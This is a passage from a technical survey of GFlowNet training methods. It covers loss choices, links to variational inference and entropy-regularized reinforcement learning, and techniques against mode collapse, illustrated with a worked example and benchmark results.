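When the sampler is correct, the ratio w(τ) equals Z for every trajectory τ. We can check that the ratios are equal without knowing Z, so the loss is the variance of log w(τ) over a batch of trajectories. MCMC avoids Z in a similar way.

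In the untrained example, the four trajectories have ratios of 4, 8, 6 and 6. With Z guessed as 1, their average trajectory balance loss is 3.17, while their log-variance loss is 0.06. Nearly all of the trajectory balance loss came from the guess of Z rather than from the policy we want to improve.

The benefit is greatest when one network serves many problems, each with its own Z. *One Proposal for Every Margin* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the log-variance loss to train a single network that fills in tables of zeros and ones with given row and column totals. Here Z is the number of tables that fit the totals, so it varies from one set of totals to another. After training on 1,904 sets of totals, the network matched or beat the best of 31 hand-designed configurations on 1,187 of 1,190 new sets. The loss accounts for only part of this result, because the team also built the problem's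 symmetries and one of the hand-designed methods into the network.

We shouldn't read Z off a network trained with trajectory balance, because the learned log Z settles at the average of the log ratios, log w(τ). This average is too low by exactly the reverse KL divergence between the sampler's trajectories and the correct ones. For the untrained policy in the example, the best-fitting Z is 5.83, while the true value is 6. Averaging the ratios without taking logarithms gives (4 + 8 + 6 + 6)/4 = 6. This second average is correct in expectation even for a poorly trained sampler, provided the sampler can reach every trajectory. With a finite number of samples, it can still give a poor estimate.

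### Using the scores of partial objects

So far the reward has arrived only at the end. In many problems, though, we can also score an unfinished object. Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Better Training of GFlowNets with Local Credit and Incomplete Trajectories*, use such scores to pass credit back without waiting. They write the flow through a partial object as

F(s) = R(s) × F̃(s)

where R(s) is the score of s as it stands, and the network only has to learn F̃(s), the forward-looking flow, which depends on the steps still to come. The detailed balance condition then becomes

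F̃(s) × P_F(s′ | s) = F̃(s′) × P_B(s | s′) × R(s′)/R(s)

The last factor is the improvement in the score from this step, so the network gets feedback at every step. In the worked example, adding b to {a} raises the score from 1 to 3, a factor of 3. The forward-looking flow is 2.5 at {a} and 1 at {a,b}, so the left side is 2.5 × 3/5 = 1.5 and the right side is 1 × 1/2 × 3 = 1.5.

Zero loss on every step still guarantees the correct distribution, so misleading partial scores slow training without changing its target. The method also works with subtrajectory balance, but not with trajectory balance, which doesn't use the flows of unfinished objects. Because each step supplies its own feedback, the network can learn from trajectories that never finish. In the team's set-building tests, training only on unfinished trajectories worked almost as well as training on complete ones.

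When building can stop at any partial object, the network doesn't need to output a flow. The flow that leaves at s is F(s) times the probability of stopping there, and it has to equal R(s), so F(s) is R(s) divided by the stopping probability. At {a}, this gives 1 ÷ (2/5) = 2.5, as before. Pan and colleagues note that Deleu and colleagues' causal-graph sampler already used a loss of this form in 2022.

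Good scores for partially built objects can matter far more than the choice among the standard losses. In the set-building comparison by Chen, Drapeau and colleagues, switching to the forward-looking version raised the number of high-reward sets found from 24.8 to 83.0 for detailed balance and from 20.0 to 89.6 for subtrajectory balance. This was close to an ideal case, because the reward of a set was the product of fixed scores for its elements, so each element's contribution was known exactly as soon as the sampler added it. The benefit is probably smaller when the value of a piece depends heavily on what comes later.

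The same team also proposed giving the forward and backward policies unequal weights in the loss. With ordinary detailed balance, this raised the number of sets found from 24.8 to 55.8. Unequal weights can pull the sampler away from the correct distribution, so the team gradually makes them equal again during training. This last stage is important for anyone who needs posterior samples.

### Crediting the right pieces

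Even an objective that assigns credit immediately can assign it to the wrong partial objects. Suppose a molecule binds well because it contains a particular ring. The molecule can be built in many orders, most of which never produce the ring on its own. Shen and colleagues argue that trajectory balance then gives the ring too little flow, because it adjusts only the building order that the sampler used. Orders that already have a lot of flow also come up more often in training and gain still more.

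Guided trajectory balance first fits the backward policy to a guide that prefers certain building orders, then trains the forward policy with ordinary trajectory balance. The guide favors partial objects that occur in many of the high-reward objects scored so far. Because any backward policy is compatible with the correct distribution, the guide affects how well the network generalizes without changing the target distribution.

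Results with the guide were mixed. The team tested it with two other changes: replaying high-reward objects from earlier in training, and giving the network the result of each possible step before it chooses one. They counted the training rounds until the sampler's mean reward reached the correct value. On a task with 34 million possible molecules, plain trajectory balance took 45,840 rounds. Replay cut this to 19,390, also changing the network cut it to 9,920, and adding the guide cut it to 5,570. The last improvement is uncertain, because the 9,920 has a standard error of 4,880. On one DNA task, only the full combination reached the correct mean. On another, the full combination reached 73% of the correct mean, while plain trajectory balance reached 78%. The guide seems worth trying when we have reason to think a few recognizable pieces determine the reward.

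### Which loss to use

Theory gives little help in ranking the losses, so the choice rests mostly on experiments. In *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, Yu (2025) derives a faster convergence rate for flow matching than for detailed balance, but Hu and colleagues note that the analysis doesn't use the squared log-ratios that people normally train with. Their own analysis does, and it gives flow matching, detailed balance and trajectory balance the same rate.

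For long trajectories, a forward-looking loss is probably the best choice if partial objects have informative scores. Otherwise, subtrajectory balance is a reasonable default, as the protein results suggest, and plain detailed balance is risky. *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) reports that detailed balance converged very slowly when the sampler had to reach a goal, because every trajectory contained the goal but most individual steps did not. Applying trajectory balance to every initial segment of the trajectory and summing the losses worked better. Building with larger pieces can also help by shortening the trajectories, as long as the number of choices at each step remains manageable.

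When each reward takes a slow simulation or a laboratory test, the number of reward evaluations matters more than the computation inside the network. All of these losses can learn from old trajectories, so we can take an object whose reward we already know, dismantle it with the backward policy and train on the resulting trajectory without evaluating the reward again. In tests by Shen and colleagues, replay more than halved the number of rounds on the large molecule task, but increased it from 13,820 to 20,575 on an artificial task. Trajectory balance with replay is a sensible starting point. Forward-looking losses are less attractive because scoring every partial object in a 60-step trajectory could take 60 evaluations instead of one, unless we can update the score with little computation after each step.

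Autoregressive text is simpler in one respect, because a language model adds each token (a word or part of a word) to the end of the text, so any given text can be built in only one way. The backward probabilities are therefore all 1, guided trajectory balance has no choice of paths to guide, and flow matching and detailed balance both reduce to a known reinforcement learning method. Trajectory balance becomes Z × P_F(x) = R(x), where P_F(x) is the probability that the model writes the text x. If one model has to handle many prompts, each prompt has its own Z. The log-variance loss avoids learning these values, but it needs several responses to the same prompt in each batch to compare. The 2026 results on tables support this choice, since that network also built each object in a fixed order and served many targets, but filling in tables is a much more regular problem than writing text. With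 a single prompt and long responses, learning one Z is easy and noise is the bigger problem, so subtrajectory balance may be the better option.

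## Training by variational inference or reinforcement learning

Long before GFlowNets existed, variational inference and reinforcement learning could both train systems that make a sequence of random choices. With a fixed backward policy, GFlowNet training is a special case of each. This makes many existing techniques available and has started a dispute about what GFlowNets added.

### Trajectory balance as variational inference

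The rewards and the backward policy together give every trajectory a target probability:

P(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ | x) / Z

In the worked example, the targets are 1/6 for "add a, stop", 1/3 for "add b, stop" and 1/4 for each of the two routes to {a,b}. The untrained sampler from the previous section gives all four a probability of 1/4. Variational inference would bring the sampler closer to the targets by minimizing the reverse KL between the two distributions over trajectories. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) proved that trajectory balance does the same on average when trained on-policy, meaning on trajectories drawn from the current sampler. *A Variational Perspective on Generative Flow Networks* (2022) derived the result independently.

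The proof is short. It uses the ratio from the log-variance loss, w(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ | x) / P_F(τ). In terms of this ratio, the trajectory balance loss is (log Z_θ − log w(τ))², and its gradient for the forward policy is

∇L_TB(τ) = 2 × (log Z_θ − log w(τ)) × ∇log P_F(τ)

The reverse KL is the average of log Z − log w(τ) over the sampler's trajectories. Adjusting the policy changes the value of log w(τ) on each trajectory, and it also changes how often each trajectory comes up. The first effect contributes the average of ∇log P_F(τ), which is zero because the probabilities must still add up to 1. Only the second effect remains:

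∇KL = average of (log Z − log w(τ)) × ∇log P_F(τ)

For the same reason, adding a constant inside the brackets leaves the average unchanged, so we can replace Z with the estimate Z_θ. The average trajectory balance gradient is therefore twice the reverse KL gradient, however bad the estimate is.

A bad estimate of Z makes the updates noisier. With Z_θ = 1, the bracket is −1.39 for "add a, stop", −2.08 for "add b, stop" and −1.79 for the other two trajectories. Every update then raises the probability of whichever trajectory the sampler drew, and these increases cancel only over many draws. If log Z_θ is instead 1.76, the average of log w(τ), the four values become 0.38, −0.32, −0.03 and −0.03. An update on "add a, stop" now makes {a} rarer, and an update on "add b, stop" makes {b} more common, as required. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a noise-reducing constant a baseline. Learning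 log Z by gradient descent amounts to keeping a running average of log w(τ), which is a standard choice of baseline.

The equivalence also means that a GFlowNet trained only on its own trajectories is as prone to missing modes as any other method that minimizes the reverse KL.

### Learning from other trajectories

The two methods differ when the trajectories come from another policy, such as a more exploratory one. A correct sampler has zero trajectory balance loss on any trajectory, so we can apply the loss unchanged. The reverse KL is an average over the sampler's own trajectories, so we would have to multiply each trajectory's contribution by an importance weight, its probability under the sampler divided by its probability under the other policy. These weights can vary enormously. If the sampler's probability is 10% higher than the other policy's at each of 100 steps, the weight is about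 13,800.

Whitammer and colleagues measured the effect on posteriors over causal graphs small enough to enumerate. Each dataset had 100 observations, which left many separate modes in the posterior. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true posterior, a symmetric measure of mismatch that is zero for a perfect sampler.

| Training method | 3 nodes | 4 nodes | 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
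| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy with weights | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

The two on-policy methods performed almost identically, as the theorem predicts. Exploration improved trajectory balance by a factor of several hundred or more, but it made the reverse KL much worse on the larger graphs.

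### Flows as soft values

Entropy-regularized, or soft, reinforcement learning is another name for maximum entropy reinforcement learning. At each step it adds to the reward the entropy, or randomness, of the policy's choice, multiplied by a weight. Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, proved that this is equivalent to GFlowNet training under three conditions:

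- The entropy weight is 1.
- The discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less, is also 1.
- Each building step from s to s′ earns a reward of log P_B(s | s′), and stopping at x earns log R(x).

The soft value V(s) is the most that a policy can expect to earn from s onward, counting both reward and entropy. When the entropy weight and discount are 1, it satisfies

V(s) = log of the sum, over possible next steps, of exp(reward for the step + value afterward)

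We can solve the worked example backward, as we did for the flows. At {a,b} the sampler can only stop, so the value is log 3. At {a} it can stop for log 1 = 0, or add b for log(1/2) and continue from a value of log 3. This gives

V({a}) = log(1 + 1/2 × 3) = log 2.5

Similarly, V({b}) = log(2 + 1/2 × 3) = log 3.5. The reward for the first step is log 1 = 0, because a one-cause set can only have come from the empty set, so V(∅) = log(2.5 + 3.5) = log 6. Every soft value is the logarithm of a flow, and the soft value of the empty set is log Z. The best policy starts by adding a with probability exp(log 2.5 − log 6) = 5/12, as before.

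Without the log P_B rewards, the values become log 4 at {a}, log 5 at {b} and log 9 at the start, as in the tree-based sampler, and the path-counting bias returns.

Halving the entropy weight squares the rewards but also squares the backward probabilities, so {a,b} gets 47% of the samples instead of the 64% that squared rewards alone would give. To sharpen the distribution correctly, we also have to multiply the log P_B rewards by the new weight.

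Tiapkin and colleagues also connected this result to variational inference. For any policy, the expected soft return from the start is log Z minus the reverse KL between trajectory distributions, so maximizing the soft return is the same as minimizing the reverse KL. For the untrained sampler, the soft return is 1.79 − 0.03 = 1.76, which was also the best baseline above.

### The dispute over novelty

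Several GFlowNet losses closely match older algorithms. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) proves that subtrajectory balance is equivalent to path consistency learning, a 2017 method that compares the values at the two ends of any stretch of a trajectory.

| GFlowNet loss | Reinforcement learning counterpart |
|---|---|
| Detailed balance | Soft Q-learning with separate outputs for value and policy |
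| Trajectory and subtrajectory balance | Path consistency learning |
| On-policy trajectory balance | Policy gradient with log Z as a baseline |

The original evidence against reinforcement learning also looks weaker now. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues found in 2021 that two soft methods sampled poorly. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that those experiments gave no reward for intermediate steps and didn't hold the entropy weight at 1, so even perfect training would have produced the wrong distribution. With the correct rewards, Munchausen DQN, an existing algorithm, converged faster on grids than trajectory, detailed and subtrajectory balance when all used a uniform backward policy. On molecules it found more modes than any of them, though its correlation with the reward was no better than that of subtrajectory balance.

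Defenders of GFlowNets can reply that soft reinforcement learning samples correctly only with an added backward policy, which came from GFlowNet research. This seems right, and the backward policy is a substantial contribution for causal graphs and molecules. It adds nothing when each object can be built in only one order, as with text written from left to right.

The other common defense of GFlowNets is that they learn off-policy without importance weights. This distinguishes them from variational inference but not from reinforcement learning, since soft Q-learning could already do this. But the equivalence with reinforcement learning doesn't fully cover learned backward policies. If the backward policy changes during training, the rewards change too, and Tiapkin and colleagues leave the theory of that case open.

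Generative flow networks are also linked to reinforcement learning without an entropy term. Under a policy that chooses every step uniformly, the value of a partial object is an average of the rewards it can lead to, whereas its flow is a sum. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (He, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each final reward by the number of options at every step leading to it, which turns the averages into sums, up to a known factor. This always works if each object can be built in only one order, but otherwise works only under extra conditions.

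### Other divergences

If trajectory balance minimizes the reverse KL, the forward KL might do better because it punishes missed modes. Whitammer and colleagues tried it on a 128 × 128 grid, where it found all four modes sooner than trajectory balance but spread probability unevenly within them. When they trained with it off-policy on molecules, the average correlation between log reward and log sampling probability never exceeded 0.1. They had to approximate samples from the target with importance weights, which brings back the problem of noise.

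Zimmermann and colleagues proposed minimizing a weighted mixture of the two KL divergences. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) returns to minimizing divergences directly and argues that this can train GFlowNets efficiently under suitable conditions. Neither approach has displaced the balance losses. Work that keeps the reverse KL and reduces the noise in its gradient has been more productive.

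### Policy gradients with a critic

A policy gradient method makes steps more likely if they led to a higher return than expected. With log Z as the baseline, every step in a trajectory is compared with the same expected return. A critic is a second network that instead predicts the soft return from each partial object under the current policy. If a promising start leads to an ordinary result, the critic can attribute the shortfall to the later steps. *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* (2024) brought this approach to GFlowNets, along with trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy.

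The critic has to keep up with a changing policy. Niu, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training*, train it with subtrajectory evaluation balance. They freeze the forward policy and require that, on average over its own trajectories,

V(s_m) + log P_F(s_m → … → s_n) = V(s_n) + log P_B(s_m → … → s_n)

This condition resembles subtrajectory balance with V in place of log F, but only the critic is adjusted to satisfy it. A separate policy gradient step then improves the forward policy. They proved that the condition holds exactly when V(s) is log F(s) minus the reverse KL over the rest of the trajectory. For the untrained sampler at {a}, the correct critic value is 0.90, below log 2.5 = 0.92.

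On a 256 × 256 grid, training was faster and steadier with the new critic than with a standard one, but final accuracy was similar. Both beat subtrajectory balance and an estimator with no learned critic. On a 64 × 64 × 64 grid, the choice of critic made little difference. For Bayesian networks with 10 nodes, the two critic-based methods converged faster than subtrajectory balance and Munchausen DQN, and only they did well on an estimate of the error in the sampling distribution.

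The method can also update the backward policy together with the critic. A reversed version learns from objects supplied by another source. When Niu and colleagues combined this version with a local search for high-reward graphs, the average reward rose but the graphs became less diverse.

### Proximal policy optimization

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy gradient method widely used to train language models. It collects a batch of trajectories and makes several updates from it before collecting another. Each update weights a step by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) adapted PPO to GFlowNets.

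Their version, entropic PPO, starts from the log P_B rewards and an entropy weight of 1. The critic measures each step's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the old policy's average, with entropy included. As the policy changes, the entropy part goes out of date. Working through the soft objective shows that the new policy π should maximize, at each partial object,

average advantage under π − KL(π ‖ π_old)

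The KL term corrects the entropy, so its weight must be exactly 1. Clipping, not the KL term, keeps the updates small. Experiments supported both claims. Without the KL term, training was nearly as good with 4 updates per batch but settled at a worse distribution with 16 or 32. Without clipping, training was unstable with 8 updates and failed with 16 or more.

The team compared entropic PPO with detailed balance, trajectory balance, subtrajectory balance, the log-variance loss and TRPO on six tasks, after tuning every method.

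| Task | Size | Result for entropic PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Four-dimensional grid | 160,000 objects | Best; the log-variance loss failed |
| DNA strings | 65,536 objects | Matched or beat all; the log-variance loss was close |
| Molecules as strings | 161,051 objects | Matched or beat all; the log-variance loss was close |
| Ising model of magnetism | 2^256 objects | Slightly ahead of trajectory balance |
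| Protein-binding molecules | About 10^16 partial and finished objects | Best on both measures |
| QM9 molecules as graphs | Up to about 128 steps | Best along with TRPO |

The larger tasks were evaluated using two bounds on log Z. Averaging log w(τ) over the sampler's own trajectories gives a lower bound, and averaging it over the target gives an upper bound that rises when the sampler misses modes. In the less sharply peaked of two Ising settings, the gap between the bounds was 0.35 for entropic PPO with two updates per batch, 0.55 for trajectory balance, 6.7 for TRPO, 101 for detailed balance and 150 for subtrajectory balance. In the sharper setting, entropic PPO and trajectory balance were practically tied, at 0.03 and 0.04.

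An Ising model has spins that point up or down and two mirror-image modes, so the average spin should be zero. With detailed balance and subtrajectory balance, the average had an absolute value above 0.9, so the sampler had found only one of the modes. This is evidence against using subtrajectory balance by default for long trajectories, despite its good results on proteins.

On the QM9 graphs, trajectory balance and the log-variance loss matched entropic PPO on the lower bound, but their upper bounds suggested that they missed modes. This evidence is less direct than the Ising result because the team had no samples from the true distribution over molecules. It reweighted a fixed dataset instead, which can reveal only failures to cover molecules in that dataset.

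Zykova-Myzina and colleagues measured progress by the number of reward evaluations, and entropic PPO still outperformed the baselines when they also made four updates per batch. TRPO did worse than in the 2024 policy-gradient paper, mainly because the earlier grids had ten times as much reward between the peaks. Policy gradients are therefore sensitive to how easily the sampler can move between modes.

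### When to use a policy gradient

Entropic PPO is now the better first choice for a large problem if the reward is quick to compute and the sampler can reach the important modes by itself. It is especially useful when trajectories are long or Z is hard to estimate. Its critic and clipping take more work to set up, so trajectory balance is still reasonable for small problems. A fixed backward policy is enough at first. The team could also learn one by alternating PPO with the method of Gritsaev and colleagues, which sped up training on the grid but made no difference for molecules written as strings.

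Trajectory balance is preferable when we already have many scored objects to replay. It is also safer when plausible hypotheses lie in isolated regions and we have another way to find them. Causal-graph posteriors based on few observations may well be like this. None of the six PPO tasks was a Bayesian posterior, and in the 2022 tests on such posteriors, on-policy training did far worse than off-policy trajectory balance. Those on-policy runs had no critic, so noise may explain part of the difference, but a critic gives no information about modes the sampler never visits.

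## Making the sampler find every plausible hypothesis

A GFlowNet can have zero training loss and still be wrong, because the loss covers only the trajectories that training samples. In the worked example, {a}, {b} and {a,b} have rewards 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the sampler always adds b first, then adds a with probability 3/7 or stops with probability 4/7, and has learned a Z of 3.5. It can follow only two trajectories, and trajectory balance holds on both:

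- add b, stop: 3.5 × 4/7 = 2, which is the reward of {b}
- add b, add a, stop: 3.5 × 3/7 = 1.5, which is the reward of {a,b} times the backward probability of this order, 3 × 1/2

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Collapsed sampler |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1/6 | 0 |
| {b} | 1/3 | 4/7 |
| {a,b} | 1/2 | 3/7 |

These samples suggest that b matters with probability 100%, when the true posterior probability is 83%, and that a matters with probability 43%, when the true figure is 67%. More training on the sampler's own trajectories would not change the sampler, because the loss is already zero on all of them. The learned Z is too low, but we could only notice that if we knew the true value was 6.

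### How a small loss can hide a large error

In practice, a neural network's policy rarely gives any step a probability of exactly zero, so *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) treats missed modes as a question of how many trajectories are sampled. If the sampler reaches a mode with probability ε, the first visit takes about 1/ε trajectories on average, and ε shrinks exponentially with the number of improbable steps needed to reach the mode.

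Suppose the collapsed sampler adds *a* first only one time in a million, and then continues correctly. With 64 trajectories per batch, this happens about once in 15,600 batches. Each trajectory that starts with *a* has a loss of about 182, but these are so rare that the average loss is only 0.0002. If we trained on all four trajectories equally often, the average would be 91.

Hu and colleagues proved a bound that includes this effect:

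symmetric KL ≤ c × √(C × average loss)

The symmetric KL is the reverse KL plus the forward KL between the sampler's distribution over finished objects and the correct one. For trajectory balance, c is the total difference between the sampler's trajectory probabilities and the correct ones, which is at most 2. To find the coverage ratio C, we divide each trajectory's share of that total difference by its share of the training data and take the largest result. If the two distributions differ on any trajectory that training never samples, C is infinite and the bound gives no information.

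That is the case for the fully collapsed sampler when it trains on its own output. For the one-in-a-million version, C is about 500,000, so the bound is 7.9 despite the tiny loss, and the actual symmetric KL is 2.3. With equal training on all four trajectories, C would be 1.2. We can't compute C in a real problem because it depends on the unknown posterior.

Hu and colleagues also describe an error that can remain even with good coverage. They split the imbalances into a part that small changes to the network's parameters could cancel and a remainder that they could not. Only the first part affects the gradient, so training can stop while the remainder is still there. In the extreme case where the untrained uniform sampler could adjust only Z, log Z would settle at 1.76 and the gradient would be zero, but a loss of 0.06 would remain. More exploration doesn't reduce this error, though a more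 flexible network might. The remainder vanishes if the network stores every flow as a separate number, which is only feasible for small problems. Hu and colleagues leave open how well real neural networks meet the conditions of their theory.

### Random steps and replay

Making the training policy more random improves coverage with almost no extra computation. At each step, the sampler takes a uniformly random action with some probability, often 0.1, and otherwise follows its own policy. In the collapsed example, the sampler would add *a* first 5% of the time and soon correct itself. But if reaching a mode took ten steps in a row that each had a 5% chance, the sampler would reach it about once in ten trillion trajectories. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) notes that a uniform component prevents mode collapse in theory, but isn't enough to find the neglected regions in reasonable time. Tempering,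 which flattens the policy's own probabilities, has the same weakness.

A replay buffer stores finished objects from earlier in training so that the sampler can train on them again. Shen and colleagues draw a fixed share of each replay batch from the highest-reward objects found so far, because GFlowNets often still produce too many low-reward objects after long training.

Replay would also fix the collapsed example. Half the time, a uniform backward policy takes {a,b} apart by removing b first, which gives the trajectory "add a, add b, stop". This trajectory is badly out of balance, and correcting it makes the sampler add a first more often, so it soon finds {a} as well. Replay can't help in this way with text written from left to right, because each text can be built in only one order.

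However, replay generally helps only with objects that the sampler has already found, and it can worsen mode collapse. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) attributes mode collapse in language models partly to repeated training on a narrow set of stored texts.

### Local search

*Local Search GFlowNets* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) improves each new object before training on it. The method undoes the object's last few steps with the backward policy, rebuilds it with the forward policy, and keeps the new version if its reward is higher. Both versions go into the training data. An alternative acceptance rule, borrowed from MCMC, sometimes keeps a worse version, and it gave slightly more varied samples in the paper's tests.

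Local search uses reward evaluations, so the team gave every method 32 per training round. Local search used them to build four new objects and revise each one seven times, while ordinary training built 32 objects from scratch. On a protein-binding task, trajectory balance found 5,228 distinct high-reward molecules with local search and 706 without it. On three RNA tasks, a score that the team calls accuracy rose from 33% to 87%, from 22% to 57%, and from 33% to 76%.

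That score is weak evidence about coverage. It is the sampler's mean reward divided by the correct mean, capped at 100%. The collapsed sampler in the example has a mean reward of 2.43, while the correct mean is 2.33, so it would score 100% despite never producing {a}.

Kim and colleagues describe local search as exploration within modes and rely on the sampler itself to move between them. Local search can find a missing hypothesis that shares most of its pieces with a known one, but it probably wouldn't find one with an entirely different structure.

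### A second network that looks for errors

*Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* trains a second GFlowNet, the Teacher, to produce objects on which the main one, the Student, has a high loss. The Teacher's reward is roughly the Student's loss, multiplied by 20 if the Student produces the object too rarely. It also includes a power of the original reward, so that the Teacher favors objects whose original reward is high. The Student trains on a mixture of its own trajectories, the Teacher's and replayed ones. Unlike a replay buffer, the Teacher may be able to find high-loss objects that have not yet appeared in training.

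The drawback is having to train a second network, whose target changes as the Student improves. The team tested the method on "deceptive" grids, where low-reward cells surround the best ones and a large central area with moderate reward can trap the sampler. The table gives the number of top-reward cells found and the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the sampler's probabilities and the correct ones. The L1 figures are on a different scale for each grid.

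| Training method | 128 × 128 grid: cells found, of 676 | L1 | Four-dimensional grid, side 32: cells found, of 1,296 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 645 | 2.20 | 17 | 1.635 |
| Random steps | 555 | 3.59 | 24 | 1.634 |
| Replay of high-loss objects | 669 | 4.88 | 47 | 1.639 |
| Replay of high-reward objects | 676 | 4.54 | 120 | 1.648 |
| Teacher | 676 | 2.13 | 247 | 1.634 |

The Teacher found the most cells, but finding more cells did not always mean matching the distribution better. On the smaller grid, replaying high-reward objects found every top cell but had twice the L1 distance of on-policy training. On the larger grid, the Teacher found about 15 times as many cells as on-policy training, with almost the same L1 distance.

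A continuous 32-dimensional target gives better evidence of coverage. Its true log Z is 164.7. The upper bound on log Z, which is looser when the sampler misses modes, was 428 with on-policy training, 356 with random steps, 210 with replay of high-loss objects and 165.8 with the Teacher.

*Avoid What You Know* uses a second GFlowNet, the explorer, to sample in proportion to the original reward, but only in regions where the main sampler puts too little probability.

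### Training a sequence of samplers

As a sampler learns the regions that are easy to reach, the loss there falls to zero, and the remaining training signal comes only from regions it rarely visits. *Boosted GFlowNets* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by freezing the first sampler and training a second on the reward the first has not accounted for.

In the collapsed example, the first sampler accounts for 2 units at {b} and 1.5 at {a,b}. That leaves 1 unit at {a}, none at {b} and 1.5 at {a,b}, so a perfect second sampler has a Z of 2.5. To draw a hypothesis, we pick a sampler with probability proportional to its Z and run it. The first then supplies 3.5/6 of the samples and the second 2.5/6. Together they produce {a} with probability 1/6, {b} with 1/3 and {a,b} with 1/2, which is exactly the posterior.

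The frozen samplers add computation, because each new one must estimate how much reward the earlier ones account for. Subtracting that estimate from the reward also fails when nothing is left or the estimate is too high, as with {b} here. The "flow-additive" version avoids this by adding the new sampler's flow to the old estimate and comparing the total with the full reward.

The team tested this version on 31 × 31 grids. On a target made of two rings, a single sampler trained without random steps found only the inner ring, and adding a second sampler cut the L1 distance from 0.0017 to 0.00026. On a target with eight peaks, adding a second sampler gave little or no improvement.

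The peptide results varied widely between runs. Without random steps, the subtracting version found an average of 2,672 distinct promising peptides, with a standard deviation of 5,870, compared with an average of 33 for a single sampler. With 30% random steps, the subtracting version found 59,787, the single sampler 4,958, and the flow-additive version 163. Boosting still needs coverage, because the proof that the combined samplers are correct assumes that training can reach every trajectory.

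*Mixture of GFlowNets* trains several samplers that exchange data and tries to make them miss different modes. If each of four samplers had an independent 50% chance of missing a mode, all four would miss it about 6% of the time. The extra samplers would help much less if the same region were hard for all of them to reach.

### Borrowing from Markov chains

Chen and colleagues based their unequal weighting of the forward and backward policies on a link with Markov chains. The ordinary balance conditions are equivalent to the reversibility of a random walk that uses the forward policy half the time and the backward policy the other half. Changing the proportions to α and 1 − α changes the condition for a single step to

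α × F(s) × P_F(s′ | s) = (1 − α) × F(s′) × P_B(s | s′)

A low α keeps the forward policy more random, and a high α concentrates it sooner on steps that have led to high rewards. The change adds little computation, but it requires choosing α and a schedule for returning it to 0.5.

High values of α worked best on molecules. With the forward-looking version of subtrajectory balance, α = 0.9 raised the number of high-reward molecules found from 16 to 39, while α = 0.1 lowered it to 8. The gain therefore came from pursuing known rewards harder rather than exploring more broadly. On medium-sized sets, the number of high-reward sets found with the same loss rose from 16 to 259, but the rank correlation between reward and sampling probability fell from 0.97 to 0.78. This trade is reasonable when searching for good objects but bad when sampling a posterior.

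Particle methods keep a population of objects, or particles, to train on. *Particle GFlowNets* (da Silva, Mesquita and Lahlou, 2026) repeatedly alters finished objects instead of building new ones from scratch, so each update needs only a few network evaluations, however long the full trajectory is. Successive objects resemble one another, so the method restarts the population when the Gelman–Rubin statistic, a standard check on whether several random walks agree, gets too high. This saves time when running the network through a whole trajectory takes longer than evaluating the reward. The method mainly speeds up training, and between restarts its small changes could get stuck in one mode, as MCMC does.

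*Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) trains a sampler on samples from sequential Monte Carlo, which builds many objects in parallel and repeatedly replaces the rest with copies of the promising ones. The learned sampler proposes the steps, so the two methods can improve each other. The abstract on Mila's website reports more accurate sampling than with either approach alone, on artificial targets with several modes and on the shapes of a small molecule. But copying can't recover a mode that none of the objects has reached.

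### Why the full gradient avoids errors

In *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, Dall'Antonia and colleagues trace the two ways of lowering the average loss, correcting errors and avoiding them, to two terms in its full gradient:

average of ∇L(τ) + average of L(τ) × ∇log P_F(τ)

Standard training uses only the first term, which corrects imbalances. Under gradient descent, the second term makes trajectories with a high loss rarer. A sampler trained with both terms may end up like the collapsed sampler above.

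Reversing the sign of the second term does not fix the problem. With log Z settled at 1.76, the untrained uniform sampler produces "add a, stop" too often (log-ratio 0.38, loss 0.14) and "add b, stop" too rarely (log-ratio −0.32, loss 0.10). The full gradient would make both trajectories rarer, while the reversed version would make both more common. Under the reversed version, overproduced trajectories could reinforce themselves, and training could settle on a wrong distribution.

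Negative Reinforce Dynamics applies the reversed term only where the log-ratio is negative, so here it would promote "add b, stop" and leave "add a, stop" to the ordinary correction. It needs no second network and adds little computation. In an idealized model where every trajectory has its own adjustable probability, Dall'Antonia and colleagues proved that it converges to the correct distribution if every trajectory starts with a positive probability. The method strengthens a weak training signal, but it can't learn from a trajectory that is never sampled, and the team still used 10% to 30% random steps in its experiments.

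On the two-ring target, the method misplaced 11% of the probability, compared with 64% for trajectory balance. It had the lowest average error on all four grids, ahead of three methods with a second network. On peptides, it found 11,637 promising sequences, versus 2,674 for the explorer from *Avoid What You Know*, 218 for the Teacher and 111 for trajectory balance.

These comparisons depend on how the team counted computation. An update to a second network counted as a step, so on the grids and peptides the methods with two networks ran for half as many iterations. On the peptide task, this meant the new method trained on twice as many sequences as the explorer. That is fair if network updates take most of the computation, but not if reward evaluations do. On eight other tasks, every method ran for the same number of iterations, and the team compared the average log reward of the best 200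 objects found. The explorer came first on four, trajectory balance on two, and the Teacher and Negative Reinforce Dynamics on one each, though several of the differences were within the spread between runs.

### What the benchmarks measure

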